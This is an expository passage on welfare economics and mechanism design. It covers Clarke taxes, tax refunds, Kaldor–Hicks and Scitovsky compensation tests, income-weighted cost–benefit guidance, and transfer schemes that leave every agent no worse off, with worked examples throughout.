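The first two terms add up to W, calculated from agent i's true value and the others' reports. The agent cannot influence hᵢ, so it does best when the organiser picks the option with the highest W, which an honest report leads the organiser to do. Honest reporting is therefore the agent's best policy whatever the others report, and the agent's payoff has the form of a difference reward, W − Dᵢ.

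If hᵢ were zero, the organiser would usually have to pay the agents large sums. Clarke's version sets hᵢ to the highest total the other agents could have had if agent i had not taken part. The organiser then never pays the agents. Each agent instead pays a tax equal to the harm its report does to the others, which is zero if its report doesn't change the decision.

Suppose the sports ground is worth +40 to Ada, who plays there, and −15 each to Ben and Cy, who live beside it. These values include each person's share of the building cost and add up to +10, so the organiser approves the project.

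| | Value | Others' total with the project | Others' best total without this person's report | Tax | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +40 | −30 | 0 | 30 | +10 |
| Ben | −15 | +25 | +25 | 0 | −15 |
| Cy | −15 | +25 | +25 | 0 | −15 |

Without Ada, the organiser would have rejected the project, so she pays 30, the amount Ben and Cy together lose. Neither Ben nor Cy changed the decision, so they pay nothing, but they also receive nothing. Everyone had a reason to be honest and the organiser chose the option with the higher W, yet Ben and Cy are worse off than if nobody had proposed the project.

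The three of them are also worse off as a group by 20, because the project adds 10 to their total and the tax removes 30. If the 30 goes to a city treasury, other residents gain it and the wider total still rises by 10. If the organiser destroys the money to keep everyone honest, the wider total falls by 20.

### Why the group can't keep the money

Giving Ada's 30 to Ben and Cy would cover their losses, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate. If both report truthfully, each receives 15 and the net positions become +10, 0 and 0, which is a Pareto improvement on having no project. If Ben knows that he will receive whatever loss he reports, he can report −20 instead. The reported total is still positive, so the project goes ahead, Ada pays 35, and Ben receives 20 for a loss of 15. If Ben and Cy both report −21, the reported total falls to −2 and the organiser rejects a project that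 was worth 10.

Splitting the tax equally among all three causes the same problem. With honest reports, each gets 10 back, which leaves Ben at −5. If he reports −24 instead, the project still goes ahead, but Ada's tax rises to 39 and his refund to 13, which leaves him at −2.

The equal refund on the new road avoids this problem because there are so many drivers. A driver who pays a toll worth 35 minutes gets back only about 0.03 minutes of that payment. With three people, each person's report can change the refund enough to make lying worthwhile.

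Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the late 1970s that no refund rule can fully solve the problem. If agents may hold any valuations, no scheme can meet three requirements at once: always choosing the option with the highest W, making honesty each agent's best policy whatever the others report, and balancing the budget, so that payments always sum to zero. They also showed that only Groves payments meet the first two requirements, so we can prove the result by showing that Groves payments cannot always balance.

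An example with two agents, Ada and Ben, shows why. Under Groves payments, each ends up with total welfare, W, minus a term that depends only on the other's report. If the payments sum to zero, the amounts Ada and Ben end up with must add up to W, so the two subtracted terms must also add up to W.

Suppose Ada and Ben each value a project at either +2 or −1. If both say +2, W is 4. If one says +2 and the other −1, the project goes ahead and W is 1. If both say −1, the organiser rejects it and W is 0. Across the two cases in which they agree, the subtracted terms include each person's term for +2 and for −1 once, and they must add up to 4 + 0 = 4. The two cases in which they disagree include the same four terms, but those must add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so no choice of terms can satisfy both requirements.

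The result rules out payments that balance for every possible set of valuations, but payments may still balance for some. It also assumes that honesty must be each agent's best choice whatever the others report. If honesty only has to be best on average, given what agents believe about each other, an organiser can balance the budget, though some agents may then prefer not to take part.

### Returning part of the tax

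An organiser can return some of the tax revenue while keeping the incentive to report honestly, as long as no agent's report affects its own refund. Martin Bailey in 1997 and Ruggiero Cavallo in 2006 proposed such schemes. Under Cavallo's rule, the organiser holds the other agents' reports fixed, finds the smallest revenue that any possible report by the remaining agent could have produced, and refunds that agent this amount divided by the number of agents. The refunds never add up to more than the actual revenue, because each is at most an equal share of it.

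For the sports ground, this rule refunds nothing if people can have any valuation. If Ben had reported +15, nobody would have owed tax, so his refund is zero. The same is true of Cy. Ada's refund is also zero, because if she had reported 0, the project would not have gone ahead and nobody would have owed tax.

The organiser can do better with some outside knowledge. If it knows that Ben and Cy can't benefit from a sports ground next door, the smallest revenue either could have produced is 15, by reporting 0. They each receive 5. Net positions become +10, −10 and −10, and the amount leaving the group falls from 30 to 20.

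Refunds recover much more when the decision is who gets a single item. Suppose ten neighbours share a building with one parking space, and the three who want it most value it at 100, 90 and 80. Under Clarke's tax, the neighbour who values it at 100 gets the space and pays 90, its value to the person who would otherwise have had it. The refund rule gives each neighbour a tenth of the second-highest value among the other nine. The two who want the space most get 8 each and the other eight get 9 each, so 88 of the 90 is refunded.

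All ten are better off than if the space had stayed empty. But if they would otherwise have drawn lots for it, the neighbour who values the space at 90 would have had an expected gain of 9 and now gets 8. Whether the scheme meets the no-loss condition therefore depends on which of these baselines is used.

For one item and n agents, the amount lost is 2/n times the gap between the second- and third-highest values. With ten agents, the loss can reach a fifth of the revenue if only two of them want the item. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer later designed refunds that keep the loss below 2% of the revenue with ten agents, even in the worst case.

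An organiser who wants to return all the tax can leave one agent out of the decision and give the tax to that agent. If Cy has no say over the sports ground, the organiser approves the project based on Ada's and Ben's reports, and Ada pays a tax of 15 to Cy. Ada ends up with a net gain of 25, Ben with a loss of 15, and Cy with 0. The payments balance, and nobody gains by lying. But Ben still loses 15, and the outcome depends on who is left out. If Ada had been left out, the organiser would have heard only from Ben and Cy and rejected a project that was worth 10 in total to the three of them.

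## Kaldor–Hicks reasoning: compensation that could be paid

Ada could have covered Ben and Cy's losses from the sports ground and still been 10 ahead, but promising to do so would have given them a reason to exaggerate their losses. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to pay. A change passes if its gainers could compensate its losers and still be ahead. The sports ground therefore passes even if Ben and Cy receive nothing.

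### The repeal of the Corn Laws

Kaldor's test case was Parliament's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports to Britain. Repeal harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. *Welfare Economics* describes the dispute that prompted Kaldor to write. In 1938 Roy Harrod argued that the community's gain exceeded the landowners' loss only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought economists had no justification for treating them as equal. Even so, in a reply to Harrod, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his disagreement with Harrod as very slender.

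If Robbins was right, an economist could say who gained and who lost from repeal but could not recommend it on economic grounds alone. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) admitted that he had recently held much the same view, but called it "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept".

Kaldor compared each person only with their own earlier position. Suppose repeal saves bread buyers £10 million a year and costs landlords £6 million. Parliament could tax the buyers £6 million and give it to the landlords, leaving the landlords no worse off and the buyers £4 million better off. This comparison doesn't require knowing whether a pound matters more to a labourer or a duke. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes Kaldor's view that showing such compensation is possible is enough to make the economist's case. Kaldor regarded the decision whether to actually pay the landlords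 as a political one.

Hicks compared measuring an economy's efficiency to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator could replace them with a thermometer of his own, but would then be reporting his own values. He could average the readings, but would have no scientific reason to choose any particular set of weights, including equal ones. Hicks preferred Kaldor's method because it required no weights.

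In his paper, Hicks first defines a "permitted reorganisation" as one that makes nobody worse off. But any change in prices hurts people on one side of the market, so no simple economic reform could qualify. He therefore redefines the term to cover any reorganisation that would allow the losers to be compensated and still show a net advantage, even if the compensation isn't paid.

### Buying acceptance and buying abandonment

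Hicks's 1939 paper uses the same test as Kaldor's. Economists later attached Hicks's name to a second version, in which a change passes if the losers could not bribe the gainers to give it up. The two versions can give different results for the same change.

Suppose Ada wants to open a noisy workshop on Ben's street. The workshop is worth £70 a week to her. Ben has little money and could pay at most £40 a week to keep the street quiet, but he would want £100 a week to put up with the noise.

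| Version | Offer | Amount needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldor's | Ada offers up to £70 for Ben to accept the workshop | £100 | fails |
| The one named after Hicks | Ben offers up to £40 for Ada to abandon it | £70 | passes |

The answers differ because how much Ben values quiet depends on what he already has. Economists call this an income effect. If he has a right to quiet, he is in effect richer and asks a high price to give it up. If he has to buy quiet, he can offer no more than he can afford. Choosing between the two versions therefore involves the same difficulty as choosing a baseline.

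Feldman explains the two money measures behind these versions. The compensating variation is the most a gainer could give up after the change and be no worse off than before, or the least a loser would have to receive to be no worse off. The equivalent variation is the payment that would have the same effect on the person if it were made instead of the change. Ben's compensating variation is −£100 and his equivalent variation is −£40.

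### How the test is related to alignment

Without income effects, the two measures are equal and the test becomes simple. Suppose each agent's utility is its money plus the money value it places on everything else:

uᵢ = mᵢ + vᵢ,

where vᵢ doesn't depend on how much money the agent has. Let Δᵢ be agent i's gain from a change before any compensation, so that total welfare W changes by

ΔW = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ.

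If ΔW is positive, the gainers can pay every loser the full amount lost and still have ΔW left between them. Conversely, if some set of transfers between the agents would leave at least one better off than before the change and none worse off, ΔW must be positive, because transfers don't change the sum. A change is therefore a Kaldor–Hicks improvement exactly when it raises W.

In a system that satisfies the two-way alignment condition, every move that benefits the mover also raises W and so passes the test. The one-way condition also permits moves that leave W unchanged, as in matching pennies, where the winner could compensate the loser only by giving back the entire gain. In the Braess example, the first driver to use the new link saves 2 units while the others lose 28, so that driver could not compensate them and the move fails the test.

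An aligned system thus ensures that gainers have enough to compensate losers, but not that they pay. Compensation is possible only if the agents have something they can transfer. The simulated visitors in the bar experiment had no money, so those on quiet nights could not have paid those on the crowded one. The rise in W was therefore not a Kaldor–Hicks improvement unless someone added a means of payment.

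### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a utility of √apples + √loaves, and compare states A and B.

| | Ada | Ben | Utilities (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 apples | 1 loaf | 1.41, 1.00 |
| State B | 1 apple | 2 loaves | 1.00, 1.41 |
| B, if Ben gives Ada 0.2 loaves | 1 apple, 0.2 loaves | 1.8 loaves | 1.45, 1.34 |
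| A, if Ada gives Ben 0.2 apples | 1.8 apples | 0.2 apples, 1 loaf | 1.34, 1.45 |

Moving from A to B hurts Ada and helps Ben. But in B, Ben could give Ada a fifth of a loaf, which would leave both better off than in A, so the move passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. Moving from B back to A hurts Ben and helps Ada. But in A, Ada could give Ben a fifth of an apple, which would leave both better off than in B, so that move passes too.

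This example is weak because Ada has only apples and Ben has only loaves in both states, so both would gain from a little trade. The compensation succeeds because it makes that trade possible, and the move itself contributes nothing. Scitovsky's own example avoids this weakness because, as Feldman notes, it used distributions that were efficient for the goods available.

Different tastes can produce the reversal between efficient states. Suppose Ada now gets 3 units of utility from each apple and 1 from each loaf, while Ben gets 1 from each apple and 3 from each loaf.

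| | Ada | Ben | Utilities (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State C | 1 apple | 1 apple, 1 loaf | 3, 4 |
| State D | 1 apple, 1 loaf | 1 loaf | 4, 3 |
| D, if Ada gives Ben half a loaf | 1 apple, ½ loaf | 1½ loaves | 3.5, 4.5 |
| C, if Ben gives Ada half an apple | 1½ apples | ½ apple, 1 loaf | 4.5, 3.5 |

In both C and D, no trade could help one person without hurting the other. Yet a move from either one to the other passes the test. Ben loses from a move to D, but D has more loaves, and Ada could use them to compensate him while giving up little herself. Ada loses from a move to C, but C has more apples, which Ben could use to compensate her in the same way.

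The reversal cannot happen when utility is money plus a fixed money value, because two states cannot each have a higher W than the other. It can happen when the value of one good in terms of another changes with the state.

Scitovsky called this an "absurd result" and proposed a double criterion, under which a change is an improvement only if it passes Kaldor's test and the reverse change fails it. The second condition is the version named after Hicks, applied to goods instead of money. The double criterion doesn't rank A against B or C against D.

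Feldman shows with a diagram that the double criterion depends on how the goods are distributed. D does not beat C under the double criterion, but it does after Ada gives Ben half a loaf, which leaves the total quantities of goods unchanged.

It can also rank policies in a circle. Suppose Parliament must choose among three policies, and under each it could leave the distribution alone or make one particular redistribution. The figures are utilities for Ada and Ben.

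| Policy | Without redistribution | With redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Q | 6, 2 | 3, 7 |
| R | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |

Suppose P is in force without redistribution, giving (2, 6). Q beats P because Q could give (3, 7), which is better for both, while nothing available under P is better for both than Q's outcome of (6, 2). In the same way, R beats Q because R could give (7, 3), which is better for both than (6, 2). P then beats R because P could give (5, 5), which is better for both than R's outcome of (4, 4). A Parliament that followed the double criterion could move from P to Q to R and back to P forever, counting each change as an improvement.

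In 1950 Paul Samuelson proposed that a new situation is better only if, for every distribution possible in the old one, redistribution in the new one could make everyone better off. This standard prevents circular rankings but leaves many choices undecided, including the choice among P, Q and R.

Lozada (2021) shows that in an economy with production, a move that increases the quantities of goods passes Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off. Suppose Ada and Ben each have one apple and one loaf, and utility is again √apples + √loaves, so each has a utility of 2. Production then rises to three apples and three loaves, but Ada gets all the apples and Ben all the loaves, so each person's utility falls to 1.73. The move passes because dividing the new total equally would give each of them 2.45.

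### Adding up compensating variations

Analysts usually estimate each person's gain or loss in money and add up the figures, rather than plan transfers of particular goods. Feldman lists conditions under which this is logically sound. One is that relative prices don't change, which is the usual assumption in cost–benefit studies. Another is that everyone has the same tastes and would divide their spending in the same proportions at any income.

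In 1974 Robin Boadway found that outside such conditions, the sum of compensating variations can be positive both for a change and for its reversal. We can illustrate this with Ada and Ben, who have different tastes. Suppose they have two apples and two loaves between them in both states, and neither wants to trade further at the prevailing prices.

| | Ada | Ben | Utilities (Ada, Ben) | Price of an apple, a loaf |
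|---|---|---|---|---|
| State X | 1 apple | 1 apple, 2 loaves | 3, 7 | £1, £3 |
| State Y | 2 apples, 1 loaf | 1 loaf | 7, 3 | £3, £1 |

A move from X to Y raises Ada's utility by 4. At the prices in Y, £1 buys her one unit of utility whichever good she chooses, so she could give up £4 and be as well off as she was in X. Ben's utility falls by 4, but £1 now buys him a loaf worth 3 units to him, so he needs only £1.33 to be compensated. The net gain is £2.67. In the move back from Y to X, Ben could give up £4 and Ada would need £1.33, so that move also shows a gain of £2.67. The round trip would appear to create £5.33, even though it leaves both of them where they started.

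The gainer cannot compensate the loser in either direction. To regain his former utility after the move to Y, Ben would have to buy one and a third loaves with £1.33, but Ada has only one. She would have to give him that loaf and an apple, which would return them both to their positions in X.

Feldman cites a 1990 proof by Blackorby and Donaldson that the sum of compensating variations is never negative for moves between efficient states, and is generally positive if relative prices change and people substitute one good for another. He concludes that the compensation criteria are all "fundamentally disappointing" as a general theory, and that applied economists have to hope price changes are small. That hope may be reasonable for a local bridge, but it is a poor one for the repeal of the Corn Laws, which was meant to make bread cheaper.

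### From possible compensation to social improvement

Even if prices stay the same, the case for calling a Kaldor–Hicks improvement a social improvement needs several steps:

1. The gains in money exceed the losses.
2. The gainers could therefore compensate the losers and still be ahead.
3. The change together with compensation would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.
4. Anything that does this is a social improvement.
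5. The change is therefore a social improvement, whether or not anyone pays the compensation.

Boadway's finding undermines the second step when prices change. Few people dispute the fourth. The argument fails at the fifth, because the third and fourth steps support the change together with a payment, while the conclusion is about the change alone. Repeal leaves the landlords £6 million a year poorer unless they receive full compensation.

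A defender could fill the gap by adding the premise that it makes no difference who gets the money. The conclusion would then follow, but the premise is the kind of value judgement that Kaldor was trying to avoid. It gives a landlord's pound the same weight as a bread buyer's, and Hicks had refused to treat equal weights as privileged.

If the gainers do pay, the test is unnecessary because the combined change is an ordinary Pareto improvement. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* uses this point to argue for voluntary contracts, since the signatures of all gainers and losers would be evidence that everyone expected to benefit. Anyone who wants the state to act because bargaining is too costly must then explain why the same costs would not obstruct the state. For some projects they would not, since a city can collect a toll from thousands of drivers who could never negotiate a contract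 with one another. But the sports ground example shows that a state can also have trouble learning what people have lost.

The test also favours people with more money, because it measures gains and losses by willingness to pay. Suppose an airport must send its planes over one of two districts with the same number of households. The noise would be equally unpleasant in both, but each household in the rich district would pay £500 a year to avoid it and each in the poor district £100. Sending the planes over the poor district passes the test, since the rich households could each pay £100 in compensation and still be £400 better off. If they don't pay, the poor district gets the noise because its residents have less money. Glick and Lozada argue that every definition of an efficiency improvement in economics is biased towards wealthy people or firms, and that textbooks on law and economics hardly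 ever mention the logical problems with Kaldor–Hicks.

Hicks was more concerned about losers than the test that bears his name might suggest. He wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He did not think compensation was always due, because he saw no generally acceptable principle for deciding who should get it. He thought the "hard-boiled" reply that people should have allowed for the risk of loss was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as inventions. But he warned that applying it every time would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency in other ways.

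He advised considering every reform together with some measure of compensation, such as a change in taxes, and counting any production lost because of that measure. He expected this to rule out many reforms whose gains were small. If repeal gained £4 million but the taxes needed to compensate the landlords reduced output by £5 million, repeal would fail under this stricter reading but pass under a simple comparison of gains and losses.

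### Posner's defence of wealth maximisation

From the late 1970s Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a judge, argued that courts should choose the rules that maximise wealth. He defined wealth as the value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for things they don't have or would demand to give up things they do. He accepted that such rules often leave some people worse off without compensation.

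Posner defended wealth maximisation partly by comparing it with utilitarianism. A utilitarian must count a thief's enjoyment of stolen goods, and in principle might have to let the thief keep them if he enjoyed them enough. Under wealth maximisation, a desire counts only if the person can back it with money or something else of value. Posner thought this protected other people's rights and rewarded productive work, because people usually earn money by supplying what others want.

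Posner also argued that losers can be said to have consented in advance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins nothing has no complaint, because the price reflected the risk. He applied the same reasoning to accident law. Suppose drivers pay £500 a year for insurance and related costs when they are liable for every accident they cause, but £450 when liable only for careless ones. A driver injured by a careful motorist gets no damages under the second rule, but has been saving £50 a year. If the £450 includes insurance against such injuries, every driver would have preferred the second rule beforehand.

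This is the ex ante version of the no-loss condition, and it is convincing only if the people who bear the risk also share the savings. A pedestrian who has never owned a car saves nothing on motor insurance and may lose a claim for damages. Posner also infers consent from what would have been in people's interest, because nobody asked them.

Ronald Dworkin attacked the underlying idea in 1980 with an example. Derek would sell his book for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, wealth rises by $1. Dworkin denied that the extra dollar made the situation better in any respect, and so denied that there was any gain to weigh against the injustice to Derek. He concluded that wealth is not valuable in itself, though increasing it might help to achieve something that is. Posner moved some way towards this position in *The Problems of Jurisprudence*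 (1990), where he wrote that the strongest argument for wealth maximisation was pragmatic, not moral.

### Kaplow's argument from the income tax

The legal economist Louis Kaplow replies instead that governments can turn efficient changes into gains for all by adjusting the income tax. The adjustment taxes away each income group's gains from the change and compensates each group for its losses. If the change passed the test, money is left over for the government to share out.

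Suppose a country has equal numbers of people earning £20,000 and £80,000. A project costs each low earner £100 and is worth £300 to each high earner.

| | Earns £20,000 | Earns £80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Project | −£100 | +£300 |
| Tax adjustment | +£100 | −£300 |
| Equal share of what is left | +£100 | +£100 |
| Net gain | +£100 | +£100 |

Hicks feared that the taxes needed for compensation would reduce production. Kaplow answers that this adjustment leaves the reward for work unchanged. The project alone makes earning £80,000 instead of £20,000 worth £400 more, and the tax adjustment removes that £400, so nobody has a new reason to work less. This assumes that the project doesn't affect people's willingness to work in some other way, as a new park might if it made free time more enjoyable.

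In 1994 Kaplow and Steven Shavell used similar reasoning to argue that courts should choose efficient rules and leave redistribution to the income tax. A legal rule that favours the poor discourages work just as a tax does, since people lose the advantage as their income rises. It also distorts the behaviour it was meant to govern, such as how carefully people drive.

The adjustment compensates income groups, but people on the same income can be affected differently. Suppose half of the low earners lose £300 from the project and the other half gain £100, for the same average loss of £100. Each receives £200 in total from the tax adjustment and the equal share, which leaves the first half £100 worse off and the second half £300 better off. The no-loss condition fails, although every income group gains on average. Similarly, New York's congestion charge affects two people on the same salary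 differently if only one of them drives into Manhattan.

Kaplow's argument works only if the government also changes the tax. If it approves the project and leaves the tax alone, the low earners lose £100 each. An analyst who expects this might give their losses extra weight. With a weight of four, their £100 loss counts as 400 against the high earners' gain of 300, and the government would reject the project. Kaplow's supporters can reply that the project would have left everyone in the example £100 better off with the right tax change. The disagreement is largely about whether legislatures will make that change.

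### Weights in official guidance

In the United States, the conventional method gives a dollar of benefit or cost the same weight whoever receives or bears it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023), its guidance on analysing regulations, departed from this by allowing agencies to weight gains and losses by income, though it did not require them to. The weight for group i was

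wᵢ = (yᵢ ÷ y_med)^(−ε),

where yᵢ is the group's median income, y_med is the national median, and ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The office set ε at 1.4. A dollar therefore counted about 2.6 times as much for a group with half the median income, and about 0.4 times as much for one with double. In Kaplow's example, each low earner's loss of 100 would count about seven times as much as the same amount for a high earner, so the project would fail by roughly 700 to 300. The 2023 version of the companion circular on federal programmes, which Vought revoked, had the same formula.

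According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the regulatory circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, directed the office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, and the office did so in February 2025. Under the 2003 circular, agencies describe distributional effects separately instead of weighting them.

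Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports keeping efficiency and distribution separate. As one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, he objected that a single weighted figure would hide whether a regulation was efficient. He recommended that agencies show the unweighted result first and weighted estimates afterwards, or simply describe who gains and who loses. He also considered the weights subjective, because evidence that an extra dollar matters less to one person as he gets richer would not show that it matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

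This objection also applies to equal weights if an agency uses the unweighted total to decide whether to proceed. Cordes's recommendation avoids it only if officials also look at the distribution of gains and losses before deciding. Even describing that distribution can be difficult. In his example, producers pay to comply with a limit on carbon emissions but may pass the cost on to workers through lower wages or to customers through higher prices. If they do, an agency that recorded only who paid first would identify the wrong losers.

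British guidance gives weights a larger role. HM Treasury's 2026 *Green Book* replaces all earlier editions. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes its stronger encouragement to use weights where relevant. But the London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* finds no major new guidance on distributional and spatial analysis, although the book repeats that both are important.

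Analysts seldom used weights in the years before these revisions. Researchers examined American, British and EU analyses from 2016 to 2020 and found only five that used them. All five were British and mainly concerned policies that moved income between richer and poorer groups.

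## Making every agent gain by transfers

Weighting losses in an official analysis can change which projects go ahead, but it doesn't compensate the people who lose. If a regulator knows every agent's payoff and agents can pay one another, it can make the winners pay the compensation that the Kaldor–Hicks test leaves hypothetical. Yan and colleagues work out how to do this while each agent still pursues its own interest.

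### Restoring each baseline and dividing the surplus

In their model, each of n agents chooses a number xᵢ, such as a price or a quantity to produce. Its payoff fᵢ depends on everyone's choices. The regulator can't choose for the agents, but it can announce a payment yᵢ to each of them that depends on what they all do. A positive payment is a subsidy and a negative one is a tax. The payments must satisfy two requirements:

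- Budget balance: y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ = 0, whatever the agents do.
- Participation constraint: fᵢ(z) + yᵢ(z) ≥ fᵢ(b) for every agent i.

Here b is the baseline, usually the equilibrium without regulation, and z is the equilibrium under the scheme. The participation constraint is the endpoint version of the no-loss condition, because it compares only z with b.

Let W be the unweighted sum of the payoffs before any payments. Yan and colleagues prove that the regulator can meet both requirements only if W(z) is at least W(b). As with the Kaldor–Hicks test, transfers don't change the sum, so the payments cancel when we add up the agents' participation constraints, which leaves this inequality.

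If the total has risen, let S = W(z) − W(b) be the surplus. Yan and colleagues show that payments meet both requirements exactly when

yᵢ(z) = fᵢ(b) − fᵢ(z) + ηᵢS,

where the shares ηᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1. The first two terms return agent i to its baseline payoff, and the last adds its share of the surplus, so it finishes with fᵢ(b) + ηᵢS. Across all the agents, the first two terms add up to −S and the last to S, so the budget balances. If there is a surplus and every share is positive, every agent gains. The MDP procedure for public goods divides a surplus by fixed shares in the same way, but does so at every step.

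### An example with two agents

Yan and colleagues illustrate the model with two agents, whom we can call Ada and Ben. Their payoffs are

f₁ = −(x₁ − 4)² − x₂² + 2x₁x₂ for Ada, and

f₂ = −(x₂ − 4)² − 2x₁x₂ for Ben.

The original example weights the two payoffs unequally. The figures below use the plain sum instead and follow from the formulas by arithmetic.

Without payments, Ada does best by choosing x₁ = 4 + x₂, and Ben by choosing x₂ = 4 − x₁. Both conditions hold only at (4, 0), which is the equilibrium. When we add the two payoffs, the terms in x₁x₂ cancel, leaving W = −(x₁ − 4)² − x₂² − (x₂ − 4)². W is highest at (4, 2).

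| | x₁, x₂ | Ada | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without payments | 4, 0 | 0 | −16 | −16 |
| Highest total, before payment | 4, 2 | 12 | −20 | −8 |
| Highest total, after Ada pays Ben 8 | 4, 2 | 4 | −12 | −8 |

The surplus is 8. If Ada and Ben share it equally, Ada pays Ben 8 and each ends up 4 above their baseline. Any payment from 4 to 12 would leave neither worse off. Ada keeps the whole surplus at 4, and Ben gets it all at 12.

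To get Ada and Ben to (4, 2), the payment has to vary with their choices. With a fixed payment of 8, Ben would still choose x₂ = 0, because the payment wouldn't change what either of them gains by acting differently. For example, Ada could pay Ben 4(x₁ + x₂ − 4). At (4, 0) she pays nothing. If Ben then raises x₂ to 2, he loses 4 and receives 8, while Ada gains 12 and pays 8. At (4, 2), neither can do better by changing only their own choice.

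Under this rule, neither agent loses at the new equilibrium, but one can lose on some paths to it. If Ada moves first from (4, 0), she does best by lowering x₁ to 2. The payment becomes −8, so Ben pays her. She gains 4, he loses 8 and the total falls by 4. Agents who adjust their choices gradually, as Yan and colleagues assume, still end up at (4, 2).

In this example, the alignment and no-loss conditions both hold at every step if Ada instead pays Ben 2x₁x₂ − x₂². Her payoff is then −(x₁ − 4)² and his is −(x₂ − 4)² − x₂². These add up to W, and each depends only on that agent's own choice, so an agent who gains by changing their choice raises W by the same amount and leaves the other unaffected. The whole surplus of 8 goes to Ben. The rule works because W has no term that mixes x₁ and x₂. When the effect of one agent's choice on W depends on the other's choice, no balanced payments between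 two agents can make each agent's choice change their own payoff by exactly as much as it changes W.

### When some agents count for more

A regulator may want to maximise a weighted total instead of the plain sum. But the plain sum still limits what the regulator can do, because it determines whether there is enough money to compensate everyone.

Yan and colleagues give Ada two-thirds of the weight and Ben one-third. The weighted total is highest at (5.6, 3.2), where Ada's payoff is 23.04 and Ben's is −36.48. Their sum, −13.44, is above the baseline of −16, so Ada could compensate Ben. But no balanced payments can make this point a Pareto efficient equilibrium.

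At an equilibrium, a very small change in x₁ has almost no effect on Ada's own payoff after payments. The two payoffs add up to W, so any effect of that change on W falls on Ben. Likewise, the effect of a small change in x₂ falls on Ada. At (5.6, 3.2), W would rise if either number fell. If both agents reduced their numbers slightly, both would gain, because each would lose almost nothing from their own reduction and benefit from the other's. With two agents, an equilibrium can be efficient only where a small change in at least one of the choices has almost no effect on W. In this example, that means x₁ = 4 or x₂ = 2. The best such point for the regulator is (5, 2), with payoffs of 15 and −24.

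A third agent, Cy, gives the regulator more freedom. If a small cut in x₁ would raise W, the regulator can set the payments so that Ben gains from the cut and Cy loses, and no small change benefits everyone. Yan and colleagues prove that with three or more agents, the regulator can reach the highest weighted total among outcomes whose plain sum is at least its baseline level. These outcomes are efficient only while the payment rules stay fixed. If the agents could agree on new rules, they could move to the highest plain sum and share the extra.

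Giving an agent more weight doesn't necessarily help it. At (5, 2) the surplus is 7 instead of 8, so with equal shares Ada gains 3.5, less than the 4 she gained when the weights were equal.

A larger difference in weights can remove the surplus, which Yan and colleagues call the agent priority paradox. If the regulator gives Ben 72% of the weight, the best point it can implement is about (1.17, 2), where Ada's payoff is −7.3 and Ben's is −8.7. Ben gains 7.3 and Ada loses the same amount, so he must give up his entire gain to compensate her, and both finish at their baselines. In an example with three firms, Yan and colleagues find that the range of weights that leaves a surplus narrows as the firms affect one another more strongly.

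The paradox arises because the weights apply to payoffs before transfers. A regulator that wants to help Ben would do better to maximise the plain sum and give him a larger share of the surplus. With a share of 1, he would gain 8 and Ada would lose nothing.

### What the mechanism assumes

The guarantees require each agent's payoff to be smooth and strictly concave in the agent's own choice, so that further increases help less and less or hurt more and more. There must also be a limit on how fast the slopes of the payoffs can change. The plain sum and the regulator's own measure must be strictly concave too, which gives each a single highest point. Finally, agents must take the settings of the payment rule as given.

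The regulator also has to know each agent's payoff at the baseline and at the target, because the payment formula includes both. It doesn't need to know how quickly each agent adjusts. If only the agents know their payoffs, they may have reason to misreport them.

The model adds a payment directly to an agent's payoff, so a unit of money must be worth the same to everyone. Otherwise, compensation that looks sufficient may still leave some agents worse off, as with toll refunds for drivers who value time differently.

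Yan and colleagues test the mechanism in a simulated network of 86 firms with joint research agreements. When a firm produces more, its partners' costs fall. In the new equilibrium, some firms earn less before payments, but taxes on the others more than cover these losses.

They also show which firms need compensation when the regulator maximises the plain sum and the firms affect one another only weakly. A firm loses before payments if twice the sum of its partners' numbers of partners is less than the square of its own number of partners. For example, a firm whose five partners have no other partners loses, since 2 × 5 = 10 is less than 5² = 25. Each of those partners gains, since 2 × 5 = 10 is more than 1² = 1. The central firm loses because it expands mainly for its partners' benefit.

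The no-loss guarantee covers only the agents in the model. In another simulation, four firms set prices for competing products. Under the mechanism, their profits after payments are the same as before, but all four prices rise, by between 8% and 30%. Yan and colleagues suggest that governments could use the mechanism to control prices without harming companies. The regulator does not have to compensate the customers who pay the higher prices, because they are not agents in the model.

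### Contracts between learning agents

Agents can also arrange payments among themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one learning agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. If any agent vetoes the contract, they all play the original game; otherwise, the transfers happen automatically.

Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma with a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5.

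| Ada, Ben | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates, cooperates | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| cooperates, defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| defects, cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| defects, defects | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Under the contract, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both expect a payoff of −1 if they sign and −2 if they don't, so both sign and cooperate, and neither has to pay.

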